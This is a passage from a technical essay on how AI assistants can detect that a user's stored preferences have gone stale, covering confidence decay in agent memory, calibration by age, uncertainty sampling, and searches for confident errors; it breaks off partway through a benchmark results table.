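Suppose the assistant tracks the user's ideal departure time, and her actual choices scatter around it with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. With no process noise, the standard deviation of the filter's estimate is about 3 minutes after 49 Mondays and remains so after 26 weeks of leave. If her first booking on returning is 90 minutes later than usual, the estimate moves by less than 2 minutes. With process noise that lets her ideal time drift by a typical 5 minutes a week, the standard deviation is about 9 minutes after the last Monday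 and 27 after her leave, and the same booking moves the estimate by nearly an hour.

For a preference that she either holds or doesn't, the equivalent step is

$$p \leftarrow (1-h)\,p + g\,(1-p),$$

where $h$ is the hazard rate and $g$ is the chance that a dropped preference returns. Setting $g$ to zero gives the calculation for the 7 a.m. train. If dropped preferences return at 0.5% a week, confidence after 26 weeks is 0.60 instead of 0.58, so ignoring reversals makes little difference over six months. Over many years it makes more, because confidence then settles at $g/(g+h)$, or 0.2, and not at zero.

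*PersonaTree* (2026), a memory system for language-model agents, contains a similar step. It stores the confidence of each belief as log-odds $\ell$, the logarithm of the probability that the belief is true divided by the probability that it is false, and updates it by

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_0 + w + e^{-\lambda d}\,(\ell_{\text{old}} - \ell_0).$$

Here $\ell_0$ is a baseline, $d$ is the time since the last update and $w$ is the weight of any new evidence, positive or negative. Without new evidence, confidence drifts back to the baseline at a rate $\lambda$ that depends on the type of belief. The designers allow a rate of zero for types that should persist, so preferences of those types are again assumed to be fixed.

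Bayesian change-point detection suits preferences that change all at once, as the nursery changes the user's Mondays. It keeps a probability for each possible run, meaning the length of time since the last change. At each step, the current run ends with probability $h$, the hazard rate, and the method makes a prediction for each possible run using only the evidence since that run began. If the user takes the 8:30 after 49 Mondays on the 7 a.m., the exception could be chance or the start of a new habit. With a hazard rate of 2% a week and even odds on her choice after a change, confidence that she wants the 7 a.m. next time falls to about 0.75, whereas Laplace's rule would still give 0.96. At 0.75, the assistant asks her which train she wants.

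All these methods need a rate of change as an input, whether it is called $h$, $Q$ or $\lambda$.

### How often preferences change

In the 13-week human study behind HorizonBench, which had 160 participants, large shifts in preferences followed 17.5% of planned events (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%). Li and colleagues based that figure on the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings. The ratings that shifted moved by an average of 3.64 points on the seven-point scale, enough to take someone from a strong liking to neutral or slightly below.

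The result depends heavily on what counts as a shift. The main estimate uses a cut-off of three points, but 45.7% of events qualify with a cut-off of two and only 6.6% with a cut-off of four.

These rates are per event and can't go directly into a formula that needs a rate per week. Participants chose both the event and the six preferences it was likely to affect, so the rates apply only when something relevant happens. They don't measure how often such events happen in an ordinary month, or how often preferences change without one.

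These figures can still be roughly converted to a weekly rate. In the events that qualified, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved, so each linked preference had about a 7.6% chance per event of being part of a large shift (0.175 × 2.61 ÷ 6). If a relevant event happens every four weeks, the weekly chance is about 1.9%, close to the rate assumed for the 7 a.m. train. It falls to 0.6% with one event a quarter and 0.15% with one a year. At 0.15%, the assistant could go more than a year before it needed to ask. For something as settled as a commute, 2% a week may well be too high.

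Some of the change in ratings is probably noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice even when nothing has changed. The sample is also unusual. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so the study may include few parents of young children. The released dataset could support a better estimate, because participants also rated 52 everyday preferences about every two weeks, whether or not anything had happened in their lives. Those ratings would give a rate of change per fortnight and some indication of how much of it is noise.

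### Half-lives in agent memory

Some memory systems for agents already reduce confidence with age, usually with a half-life. In Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, the confidence of a stored fact at the moment the agent reads it is

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/H},$$

where $c_0$ is the confidence at the time of writing, $t$ is the fact's age and $H$ is the half-life, which is 30 days by default. This has the same form as the hazard-rate calculation, so it is easy to compare the two. A half-life of 30 days is equivalent to a hazard rate of 15% a week, while a rate of 2% a week corresponds to a half-life of about 240 days.

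With the default setting, a belief recorded at 0.98 drops below 0.9 on the fourth day. By the following Sunday it is at 0.83, so an assistant using this number in the ask rule would ask about the train every week, even if each answer restored its confidence to 0.98. After six months without an answer, the figure would be 0.015, which would mean the user almost certainly no longer wanted the 7 a.m. train. Brady instead uses the score to make old facts gradually lose influence, which doesn't require an accurate probability. His test of the system lasted only 23 days, less than one half-life.

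No single half-life could suit everything an assistant remembers. A nut allergy may last a lifetime, while a preference for hotels near a particular client may end with the project. *CAPTURE* (2026) therefore sorts beliefs into three layers with different decay rates. *FadeMem* (2026) makes more important memories decay more slowly, but importance is a poor guide to how long a belief stays true. A delivery address is important and can change overnight, and slower decay would keep the agent confident in the beliefs where a mistake does the most harm. In *Zengram-Lite* (Zhang, 2026), a fact's importance decays with a half-life, but its confidence changes only when something confirms or contradicts it, so an old fact that nobody has mentioned since it was stored keeps its original confidence.

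A second fault is that many systems reset a memory's age when the agent uses it. *FadeMem* strengthens a memory each time the agent accesses it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a decay function based on the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory. If the assistant looks up "prefers the 7 a.m. train" every Sunday, the memory never appears more than a week old, even if the user has wanted a later train for half a year. A preference that the agent rarely needs loses confidence even if it is still true.

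These designs borrow from human forgetting, in which memories fade with disuse and grow stronger with recall. That makes sense for deciding what to keep in a limited store, since a memory the agent uses often is probably worth keeping. But the agent can't tell from how often it uses a record whether the user still agrees with it.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines a 30-day half-life for confidence with bonuses for use and feedback. The bonus for use is deliberately small, about 0.03 after 26 uses. But each instance of positive feedback adds another 0.03, and the paper's explanation of its weights counts silent acceptance as positive feedback. With these settings, a belief recorded at 0.85 falls to about 0.01 after 26 weeks without use. If the agent uses it every week and the user says nothing, its confidence is still about 0.83 after the same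 period.

Making a memory look recent can also affect the model that reads it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave models an outdated note and varied its label, date, source and position independently. Giving the note a newer date caused the most damage in the largest models tested. So an agent that overwrites a record's date whenever it uses the record may remove a cue that a more capable model would rely on.

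It would be better to reset a belief's age only when evidence arrives from outside the agent. *CAPTURE* measures age from the last time something corroborated the belief. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives each belief a staleness score based on the time since the agent last verified it, separate from the model's own confidence. An old belief can then be considered for checking even if the model's confidence in it is complete.

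### Measuring confidence by age

Correcting an assistant's overall calibration does little for its old beliefs if most of its beliefs are fairly new. Suppose it stores 1,000 preferences, each with a confidence of 0.98. 98% of the 900 new ones are true, but only 58% of the 100 that are six months old are. Overall, 94% are true, so the assistant looks only four points overconfident.

The usual remedy would be to recalibrate, using past results to learn how often beliefs with each confidence score are correct. But all 1,000 beliefs have the same score, so they all get the same corrected value of 0.94. Average confidence now matches average accuracy, but every belief is still above the threshold of 0.9, so the assistant asks about none of them. Of its 60 mistaken beliefs, 42 are among the 100 old ones. A correction that also accounted for age would give 0.98 to the fresh beliefs and 0.58 to the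 old ones, so the assistant would ask about the old ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of correction in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. They train a statistical model to estimate the chance that a stored claim is wrong, using the claim's recency, source, consistency with other memories and several other features, and then calibrate the estimate. The language model's own confidence is only one of the inputs because they consider it informative but too high. The training data come from simulated tasks in which the researchers chose what would change, so the link the statistical model learns between age and error may not hold for real users.

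Evaluations of memory seldom compare confidence between new and old memories. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) found that one system's confidence was off by about 10 points on average, and it reports this error by category and by difficulty. The error ranged only from 9 to 12 points across categories, but it could still differ greatly between new memories and old ones.

*Route to Remember* (2026) reports results by age for a model that learns memories into its own weights. On the newest material, the model answered 59.9% of questions correctly and declined to answer 7.1%. On the oldest material in that breakdown, it answered 33.6% correctly and declined to answer 9.3%, while the share of made-up answers rose from 33.0% to 57.2%. The cause is different, because this model had forgotten the information, whereas an assistant with a stale belief remembers it perfectly. The pattern is still worrying,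 because the model became much less accurate but declined to answer only slightly more often.

*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring confidence in old memories directly. The researchers showed three models a note about a user, the date it was written and a current date eight months later, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether the note still held. Notes worded like "the user is working at Corvida" scored 16 to 32 points lower than equally old notes worded like "the user works at Corvida".

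Assistants often change the wording when they store a memory. In 210 of 381 matched pairs, the model writing the note turned "I am working" into "works" while leaving "I work" alone, and the opposite never happened. When the researchers made only that change in existing notes, the models' estimates rose by 18 to 37 points. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory systems similarly rewriting hedged remarks as firm statements, which agents then act on. An agent can therefore be too confident in a record as soon as it is stored.

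Models also don't always act on the doubts they express. When Panthi and colleagues asked whether it was safe to assume that an eight-month-old fact was still true, all but one of the models said no in nearly every case. But when the researchers gave models old notes along with a request that called for them, the models used 97–100% of the outdated facts. They even used almost all the facts whose stated end date had passed.

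In a later test, models saw each note's date and had a tool for checking the fact with the user. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 checked every note that was a month old or more, while Gemma 4 31B never checked. GLM-5.2 fell in between, acting without asking on 64% of the eight-month-old "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" ones. So some current models do respond to a note's age when they can see its date and can easily ask. But checking every month-old note would interrupt the user about many preferences that haven't changed.

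The people and employers in these tests are invented, so there is no true answer to compare the models' estimates with. No published study appears to have recorded a model's confidence in real users' preferences of different ages and checked how many still held. The repeated ratings that Li and colleagues released could show how many preferences still held.

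## What a learner misses when it queries only uncertain cases

To adjust its confidence in old beliefs for their age, an assistant has to know how many of them are still true, and it can count only the ones it has checked. Machine learning researchers have long studied which cases a learner should check when answers are hard to get. Most of their work concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, but one of its lessons applies to any learner. If a learner asks only about cases it is unsure of, a preference can change among the cases it is sure of without the learner collecting any evidence of the change.

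### How uncertainty sampling works

In active learning, a model chooses which cases to request true answers, or labels, for. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) describes two common settings. In one, the model chooses from a fixed pool and can compare all the cases before it requests any labels. In the other, cases arrive in a stream, and the model often has to decide about one before it sees the next. A booking assistant works with a stream, since it has to decide on Sunday evening whether to ask about Monday's train.

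Uncertainty sampling means requesting the true answer only for the cases a model is least sure of. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for case $x$, its confidence in that case is the largest of these probabilities, and it picks

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\ \max_y\ P(y \mid x).$$

A classifier that queries only uncertain cases will request a label for a film it rates 55% likely to be a comedy, but not for one it rates 97% likely. The cases it is least certain about lie close to the decision boundary, where its predicted label changes.

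Asking only about uncertain cases can save a great deal of effort. Suppose a viewer likes every film below a certain length but has never said what that length is. A learner with 1,000 films sorted by length can ask about the middle one, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and repeat until it finds the cut-off in about 10 questions. A learner that picked films at random would have to ask about both the longest film she likes and the shortest one she doesn't, and it would need about 700 questions for an even chance of doing so.

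But most of those 10 questions are about films near the cut-off. Once the learner has found the cut-off, it has no reason to ask about a 70-minute film again. If the viewer later stops liking very short films, the learner will keep recommending them.

Uncertainty sampling can fail even when nothing changes. *k-Volume* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier whose boundary is in the wrong place. It classifies only the cases nearest the boundary correctly, so it may query only those and never discover its mistakes. In *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach*, Kottke, Herde and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that uncertainty sampling does not search for large regions of wrong answers and can do worse than choosing cases at random.

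### Why no method can detect a change it never asks about

Suppose the assistant also books the user's trips on other days, and it has learned that she takes the 7 a.m. train when her first meeting starts before about 10 and the 8:30 when it starts later. The assistant is unsure only when the meeting starts between 9:45 and 10:15, so it asks only on those days.

The assistant would discover the change caused by the nursery fairly soon. The 7 a.m. train no longer works for the user on any day, so the next time she has a 9:45 meeting and the assistant asks, she will choose the 8:30. But suppose her manager instead lets her join 9 a.m. meetings by phone from the train. She now wants the 8:30 on those days, and her other preferences stay the same. The assistant is sure about 9 a.m. meetings, so it doesn't ask about them, and every question it does ask gets the same answer as before.

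The general argument compares two worlds. Let $f(x)$ be the right answer for case $x$ if nothing has changed and $g(x)$ the right answer if something has, and let $Q$ be the set of cases the learner ever queries. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere in $Q$ and differ only outside it, and that the same cases arrive in both worlds. The learner starts in the same state in each world and sees the same first case, so it makes the same decision about whether to query it. If it does, it gets the same answer, because the case is in $Q$. It therefore reaches the second case in the same state in both worlds, and the same reasoning applies to every later case. After any number of cases, its data $D$ are identical in the two worlds, so $D$ is equally probable in both, and Bayes' rule gives

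$$\frac{P(\text{changed} \mid D)}{P(\text{unchanged} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{unchanged})}.$$

The data $D$ do not alter the odds that a change occurred. Any method of detecting change has only $D$ to work with, so it reports a change equally often whether or not one occurred. If it gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it also detects only 1% of real changes. A larger model or a better statistical test would not help, because $D$ contains no information about the change.

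The learner has one way to avoid this problem without new data. Its prior assumptions, which form the right-hand side of the equation, can include a hazard rate for preference changes. With a rate above zero, the learner eventually becomes unsure enough to ask, so the case joins $Q$ and the two worlds no longer look alike. If the learner assumes a rate of zero, nothing in the data will correct that assumption.

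An assistant that only watches its inputs can miss a changed preference. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) distinguishes concept drift, a change over time in the right answer for the same input, $P(y \mid x)$, from a change in the mix of inputs, $P(x)$. If a user who always went to London starts going to Leeds, the mix of her requests changes and the assistant can see it. But if only her preferred departure time changes, her requests look the same as before, and the assistant needs an answer from her to find out. Careful reading can help with an implicit change, because it leaves a trace in the inputs.

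A learner can also get feedback it didn't ask for, such as a complaint, though this is more common in some settings than in others. A bank's customers eventually report fraud on their accounts, so the bank learns which payments its system wrongly approved. When a user says nothing about a booking, the silence is harder to interpret. Recommender systems have the same problem with items that people accept without comment.

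### Adding chance to the choice of queries

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) note in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* that the most uncertain cases typically cluster around the decision boundary, so a learner that queries only those will miss changes elsewhere and fail to adapt. A learner that sometimes queries cases at random leaves no region permanently unchecked. The paper builds on this idea and compares four strategies for choosing which cases in a stream to label on a limited budget.

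| Strategy | When the learner requests a label |
|---|---|
| Random | With the same probability for every case |
| Fixed uncertainty | When its confidence is below a fixed threshold |
| Variable uncertainty | When its confidence is below a threshold that moves |
| Variable uncertainty with randomisation | When its confidence is below the moving threshold multiplied by a random number |

An assistant that uses the ask threshold follows the fixed strategy, so it stops asking altogether if it becomes confident about everything. The moving threshold prevents that by rising each time the learner doesn't ask about a case, until some cases fall below it. But the learner still requests labels only for the cases it is least sure of, so it can keep missing a change in the cases it is surest of.

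The randomised version handles each new case as follows.

1. The learner checks how much of its label budget it has used. If it has reached the limit, it makes a prediction and moves on.
2. It computes its confidence $\hat{p}$ in its best label for the case.
3. It draws a random multiplier $\eta$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and multiplies the current threshold $\theta$ by it.
4. If $\hat{p} < \theta\eta$, it requests the label, learns from it, and lowers $\theta$ slightly, for example by 1%. Otherwise it raises $\theta$ by the same percentage.

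The learner draws a new random multiplier for each case but carries $\theta$ over to the next. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.9 and the multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner then queries a case at 0.6 confidence almost every time, a case at 0.98 about 19% of the time, and a case it is completely certain about 13% of the time. Without the multiplier, it would not query either of the two confident cases until $\theta$ had risen above 0.98.

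In a two-dimensional simulation, Zliobaite and colleagues placed the change either near the decision boundary or far from it. Uncertainty sampling handled the nearby change better than any other strategy because it was already requesting labels there, but it missed the remote change completely. Similarly, in the film example, the learner can detect that a viewer has started to accept slightly longer films, because the answers change at the cut-off, where it asks. It misses a new dislike of very short films because that doesn't change the answers at the cut-off.

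They also built streams from film and news data in which an imaginary user's changing interests determined what was relevant. This resembles the problem of a stored preference, because the same film can be relevant one month and irrelevant the next. However, the researchers chose when the interests changed, so these streams can't show how often real interests change.

When preferences don't change, random querying is less efficient, because the learner could have used each label for a confident case on one near the decision boundary. If it chooses a fifth of its queries at random, it needs about 25% more labels to cover the same number of uncertain cases. The random labels are of some use, but most of them confirm what the learner already predicted.

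The extended version of the work, *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (2014), includes a strategy that splits the stream at random into two parts and requests labels by uncertainty in one and at random in the other. The learner trains on labels from both parts but looks for signs of change only in the random part, because labels chosen by uncertainty are a biased sample. They come mostly from hard cases, so the learner's error rate on them indicates little about how often it is wrong when it is confident.

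De Rosa (2016), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data*, objects that these strategies ignore how much evidence lies behind a confidence score. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and its estimate for a leaf is the share of past cases there with each label. A leaf where three out of three cases were positive gets the same estimate as one where 300 out of 300 were. His method uses the number of labels to decide whether a leaf's answer is settled, and it still queries settled leaves at a very small rate. That is better than never asking, but his guarantee assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover settled answers that later become wrong.

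Pyeon and colleagues choose queries without using the model's confidence at all. Their method is for concept drift that affects only part of the input space, such as a change of behaviour in one group of customers. At each step it divides a small label budget in two and uses one part near the model's recent mistakes. It picks a past case with probability proportional to the model's squared error on that case, then queries a point close to it. A case with an error of 90 minutes is therefore 81 times as likely to be picked as one with an error of 10 minutes.

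The rest of the budget goes to places it hasn't checked for a while. The method divides the inputs into cells, picks one at random and accepts it with probability

$$p = \min\left\{\frac{\Delta t}{\min\{t, |\mathcal{G}|\}},\ 1\right\},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since it last requested a label in that cell, $t$ is the time since monitoring began and $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of cells. If it rejects the cell, it draws another. With 50 cells, and after at least 50 steps, it accepts a cell it checked 10 steps ago 20% of the time and one it last checked 50 steps ago every time. In simulations and on data from the UK electricity market, this detected local changes with fewer labels than the methods Pyeon and colleagues compared it with.

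This clock suits stored preferences because $\Delta t$ resets to zero only when an answer arrives, not each time the agent uses the record.

### When uncertainty sampling copes with change

In *Empirical Comparison of Active Learning Strategies for Handling Temporal Drift* (2015), Kumar, Shah and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling was often the best active strategy when the right answers changed over time, which looks like the opposite conclusion.

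One test simulates a news filter whose user's interests keep changing. In each period the learner receives 1,000 new documents, 50 from each of 20 topics, and can request labels for either 10 or 100 of them. Two or four topics count as interesting. Before the next period, the user's interest switches to a different topic with a probability of 20%, 50% or 100%, depending on the setting. Another test concerns network intrusions, where the kinds of attack change over time but all still count as attacks. In all but one of the 144 settings, the best active strategy was statistically at least as good as random sampling, and it was significantly better in about half.

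The comparison somewhat favours the active strategies. Kumar and colleagues combined each way of choosing queries with six ways of building the model, so they compared the best of 24 active combinations with the best of six random ones. But there are also good reasons to expect uncertainty sampling to do well here.

The learner must use its whole quota in every period, even if it is confident about nearly everything, whereas an assistant with an ask threshold may ask nothing for months. When one interesting topic replaces another, the right answer changes for 100 of the 1,000 documents, so the learner is likely to query some of them. The learner also retrains in each period, and when the user's interests changed, the models that did best gave rapidly decreasing weight to old labels. This weighting makes a model less likely to remain confident in an answer it learned long ago.

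Kumar and colleagues summarise the 2011 study as a win for random sampling, and they give another reason why their own results differ. The learner in that study saw cases in a stream, so it had to decide immediately whether to query each one and couldn't return to it. In their setting, the learner can compare all the cases from a period before choosing which to query.

Even under these conditions, the advantage shrank as interests changed more. Choosing 100 documents at random almost always gave a better model than choosing 10 with an active strategy. In the tests where only the mix of subtopics or attack types changed, the second-best active strategy was certainty sampling, which requests labels for the cases the model is most confident about.

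So the two results are compatible. Uncertainty sampling can keep up with changes that affect the cases a learner is unsure of, especially if the learner must keep asking and discounts old evidence. It fails when a change affects only cases the learner is sure of and stays sure of. An assistant with a long-standing belief about Monday's train is usually in the second situation, because the change may involve a single preference and no quota requires it to ask.

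### Better uncertainty estimates do not always help

If a learner's confidence were accurate everywhere, it would be unsure where it was likely to be wrong, and uncertainty sampling would find those cases. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on unfamiliar cases, using models that predict properties of materials. In one experiment, they trained a model on compounds without fluorine and then let it choose which fluorine compounds to learn from.

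The model's average error in predicting formation energy, a measure of how stable a compound is, was about 30 times as large on fluorine compounds as on familiar ones. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers trained five versions of the model and measured how much their predictions differed. They then calibrated these estimates to match the model's actual errors on familiar compounds. The calibration didn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar compounds, and in some cases it made the estimates for them worse.

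Calibration also did little to improve the choice of queries. Until the model had received about 20% of the available fluorine compounds, choosing them at random worked at least as well as choosing the most uncertain ones, with or without calibration. In predicting the band gap, an electronic property, no uncertainty method beat random choice on fluorine compounds. With iron, which the model handled almost as well as familiar elements, uncertainty sampling sometimes did slightly better than random choice, but the difference was within the margin of error.

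One of their calibration methods multiplies all uncertainties by the same factor. This can make the numbers more accurate on average, but it doesn't change their ranking, so the model asks about the same cases in the same order. Similarly, an assistant that lowered all its confidence scores by a fixed proportion would ask more questions, but it would still start with the preferences it already doubted, and the 7 a.m. train would still be near the end of the list.

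The comparison with stale preferences is imperfect. A chemist can see that a compound contains fluorine, and a model could at least flag that the element was absent from its training data. The assistant's task is probably harder, because a request looks equally familiar whether or not the user's preference has changed.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Some researchers no longer rely on a model's own uncertainty to find its errors. For *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find a classifier's unknown unknowns, the cases it gets wrong while confident it is right.

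They worked with classifiers that detect hate speech and adult content so that advertisers can avoid pages containing it. Checking random pages for errors is very inefficient because fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier catches 95% of those pages, a person would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed. Nobody reports these errors, so the company may never learn of them.

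In the first version of the system, workers on a crowdsourcing site were asked to submit web addresses they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five submissions and up to 50 cents for each real error. This worked badly because other people had to judge each page, so the workers might wait hours for their results. Attenberg and colleagues then showed them the classifier's verdict immediately. But the workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed, and some cheated by insisting that correct verdicts were wrong.

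The final version had a separate task for each of the two kinds of error and based the reward on the classifier's confidence. A worker who found a page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one who found an error at 75% confidence earned less. Workers also earned a small reward for pages that the classifier got right but was unsure about.

For comparison, other people checked a stratified sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence. They found errors in 16% of the pages they checked for adult content and 9% of those they checked for hate speech. Among the pages that the paid workers submitted, the error rates were more than 25% for adult content and 27% for hate speech. These percentages measure how well each method finds errors, and the classifiers were wrong far less often in normal use.

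The kinds of error also differed. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. Most of the errors in the stratified sample were close to the decision boundary. Attenberg and colleagues could have found more errors in that sample by taking more pages from the low-confidence bands, but those extra errors would have been known unknowns.

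They also checked whether the confident errors had anything in common. A new classifier trained on some of the workers' finds did well on the rest, so the errors followed regular patterns that the original had missed and weren't just odd pages. But the new classifier did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and training on those errors didn't help much with the workers' finds. This is direct evidence that a model may learn little about its confident errors from cases it is unsure of.

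### Searching for confident errors automatically

Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose classifier labelled a white dog as a cat, used an algorithm instead of a crowd to choose which cases to check. A person still supplies the true labels. The algorithm chooses only from predictions made with a confidence above some level, 65% in their experiments, and it works in two stages.

It first divides these predictions into groups of cases with similar features and confidence scores. In the experiment with cats and dogs, one group turned out to be white chihuahuas, another white cats and another brown dogs.

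It then has to decide which groups to query. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, with the groups as the slot machines. The algorithm queries one case from each group and after that always chooses the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_t(i) + b_t(i),$$

where $\bar{u}_t(i)$ is the average reward from the group so far and $b_t(i)$ is a bonus for groups it has tried less often. On the pictures, a query that reveals an error earns 0.8 and any other query loses 0.2. The algorithm also gives less weight to old results as it uses up a group. If a group had 40 unchecked cases when a query was made and now has 20, the result of that query counts half as much, since the remaining cases may no longer contain the same share of errors.

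In the cat and dog experiment, the algorithm soon queried mostly white and brown dogs and few white cats, because the classifier had seen white cats in training and rarely got them wrong. Its total reward was closer to the best achievable than the totals from querying at random, querying the cases the classifier was least confident about, or querying the cases least like the training data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method assumes that errors cluster in particular regions and that the available features distinguish those regions from others. Without such features, no method could do better than blind search.

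Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that counting errors is the wrong goal. The bandit gets the same reward for its tenth picture of nearly the same cat as for the first sign of a different blind spot. It gets no extra reward for showing how far a blind spot extends, or for finding an error that affects many cases rather than a rare one. Since the easiest way to find another error is to look near the last one, the bandit tends to keep searching the same area. In their version of the cat and dog experiment, three of the first five errors it found were pictures of similar-looking cats.

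They propose to reward coverage instead. An error that the search has found helps to explain cases similar to it, and the value of a set of queries is

$$U = \sum_x c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\ \text{sim}(x, q),$$

where $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence in case $x$, $S$ is the set of errors found so far and $\text{sim}(x,q)$ is the similarity between $x$ and $q$, from 0 to 1. If nothing in $S$ resembles a case, a new error of exactly that kind adds its full confidence to the total. If $S$ already contains an error with a similarity of 0.8 to it, the new one adds only a fifth as much.

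Their search picks the case with the highest product of two numbers, its estimated chance of being an error and the coverage it would add. The estimated chance for a group of similar cases changes with each answer:

$$\phi = \frac{\lambda\phi_0 + \text{errors found in the group}}{\lambda + \text{queries made in the group}}.$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the chance estimated before any query, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that estimate keeps. If $\phi_0$ is 2% and $\lambda$ is 5, one query that finds an error raises the estimate for the rest of the group to about 18%.

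On four datasets, this search achieved 24–46% more coverage than the bandit. On average, it achieved 61% of the coverage that a similar search could have achieved if it had known where all the errors were. The bandit did worse even than querying the least confident cases, but Lakkaraju and colleagues did not design the bandit to maximise coverage, so this is not a very fair test.

More surprisingly, the search did better when it started from the classifier's confidence than when it treated every case as equally likely to be an error. The classifier was fairly sure about all these cases, but it was presumably wrong less often at 99% confidence than at 70%. So confidence can still help in choosing which confident beliefs to check first. It would help much less with stale preferences, because an agent becomes very confident about a long habit, and the habit can end in a week.

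### What carries over to one user

The two-worlds argument applies unchanged to a personal assistant. The search methods are harder to transfer, mainly because they need many more answers than one person would want to give.

Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed their algorithm to query 20% of the confident predictions. For an assistant with 40 stored preferences, that would be eight questions. If it had sorted the preferences into 10 groups, it would run out of questions before trying each group once, so the bandit could never use what it had learned. Paid workers also couldn't search for the assistant's mistakes, because only the user knows the answers.

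Random queries also work slowly when requests are few. Suppose a user makes 10 requests a week, the assistant queries 2% of them at random, and the preference that has changed matters for 5% of them. Each request then has a 0.1% chance of revealing the change. Over 1,000 requests, which take nearly two years, the assistant has a 63% chance of discovering it. A company with 10,000 such customers handles 1,000 requests in less than two hours, so it would quickly notice a change that affected all of them, such as a new timetable, but not one that affected a single customer, such as a new nursery.

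Errors seem to cluster here too. In the human study behind *HorizonBench*, the life events that caused large shifts changed more than one preference at once, so someone with one stale preference probably has others. If the assistant groups related preferences and uses Bansal and Weld's formula, learning that the user no longer wants the 7 a.m. train could lower its confidence in the others from 98% to about 82%. That is below the 90% threshold for asking, so under the ordinary rule it would ask about them when they next mattered.

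Forming the right groups is difficult. The classifier's mistakes with white dogs looked alike, so an algorithm could group them by colour. A nursery might change a parent's preferences about which train to take, a gym class and a regular dinner with friends, and the records of these have little in common except that they belong to a parent of a small child. Grouping by similar wording would put the train preference with other preferences about trains. An assistant would have to group preferences by the events that could change them, which requires some knowledge of how people live.

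Apart from its age and subject, a stale record has no feature that marks it as stale. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect no method to beat blind search in this situation. However, age and subject can help identify stale records if the assistant knows how quickly each kind of preference goes out of date.

A provider with many users could measure that. It could ask one question each of 1,000 randomly chosen users whose assistants hold a six-month-old travel preference. If 58% of those preferences were still current, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and each user asked would have lost one unit. The choice of users must be random, or at least independent of the assistants' confidence, because answers from only the users of unsure assistants would show nothing about the confident assistants. The result would show how confident the remaining users' assistants should be in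 preferences of that age, though not which of those users had changed their minds.

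## Whether language models infer a change the user never states

A provider's survey can't identify the user whose daughter has started nursery, but her own assistant may find evidence of the change in an unrelated request. If she asks for packed-lunch ideas and mentions that the nursery opens at 8, the assistant has a reason to doubt that she still takes the 7 a.m. train, without asking her a question.

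The remark doesn't have to reveal which train she wants now. It only has to make the assistant unsure enough to ask. If $m$ is the remark, Bayes' rule for odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{holds} \mid m)}{P(\text{changed} \mid m)} = \frac{P(\text{holds})}{P(\text{changed})} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{holds})}{P(m \mid \text{changed})}.$$

A confidence of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, and the ask threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The assistant should therefore ask if the remark is more than about 5.4 times as likely from a user who has dropped the 7 a.m. train as from one who hasn't. A parent who has to be at a nursery at 8 can't catch a 7 a.m. train unless someone else does the drop-off, so the remark is probably strong enough evidence, but the assistant has to connect the nursery with the train to use it.

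### Direct and propagated conflicts

STALE, the test by Chao and colleagues, contains 400 scenarios in which an early message supports a belief about the user and a later message undermines it without denying or correcting it. They call this an implicit conflict. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user says he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later message is about something else but makes the old belief false, as when a user who keeps two evenings a week free for friends starts a rotation of night shifts that usually leaves only one. The example of the nursery and the 7 a.m. train is also a propagated conflict.

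Language models wrote the messages, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed each pair in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They filtered the other 48 sessions so that nothing else in the history would reveal the change.

Each scenario has three test questions, which the model answers separately. In one example, a user who loves cycling 10 miles to the office later complains that a leg cast has to stay on for six more weeks.

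1. The first question asks outright whether the user still cycles to work.
2. The second has a false premise. It asks for a scenic new cycling route to work, since the user enjoys the daily ride.
3. The third is an ordinary request. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there.

The table gives the share of correct answers for the two models with the highest overall scores and for GPT-5.4.

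| Model | Conflict | Asked outright | False premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 92% | 30% | 71% |
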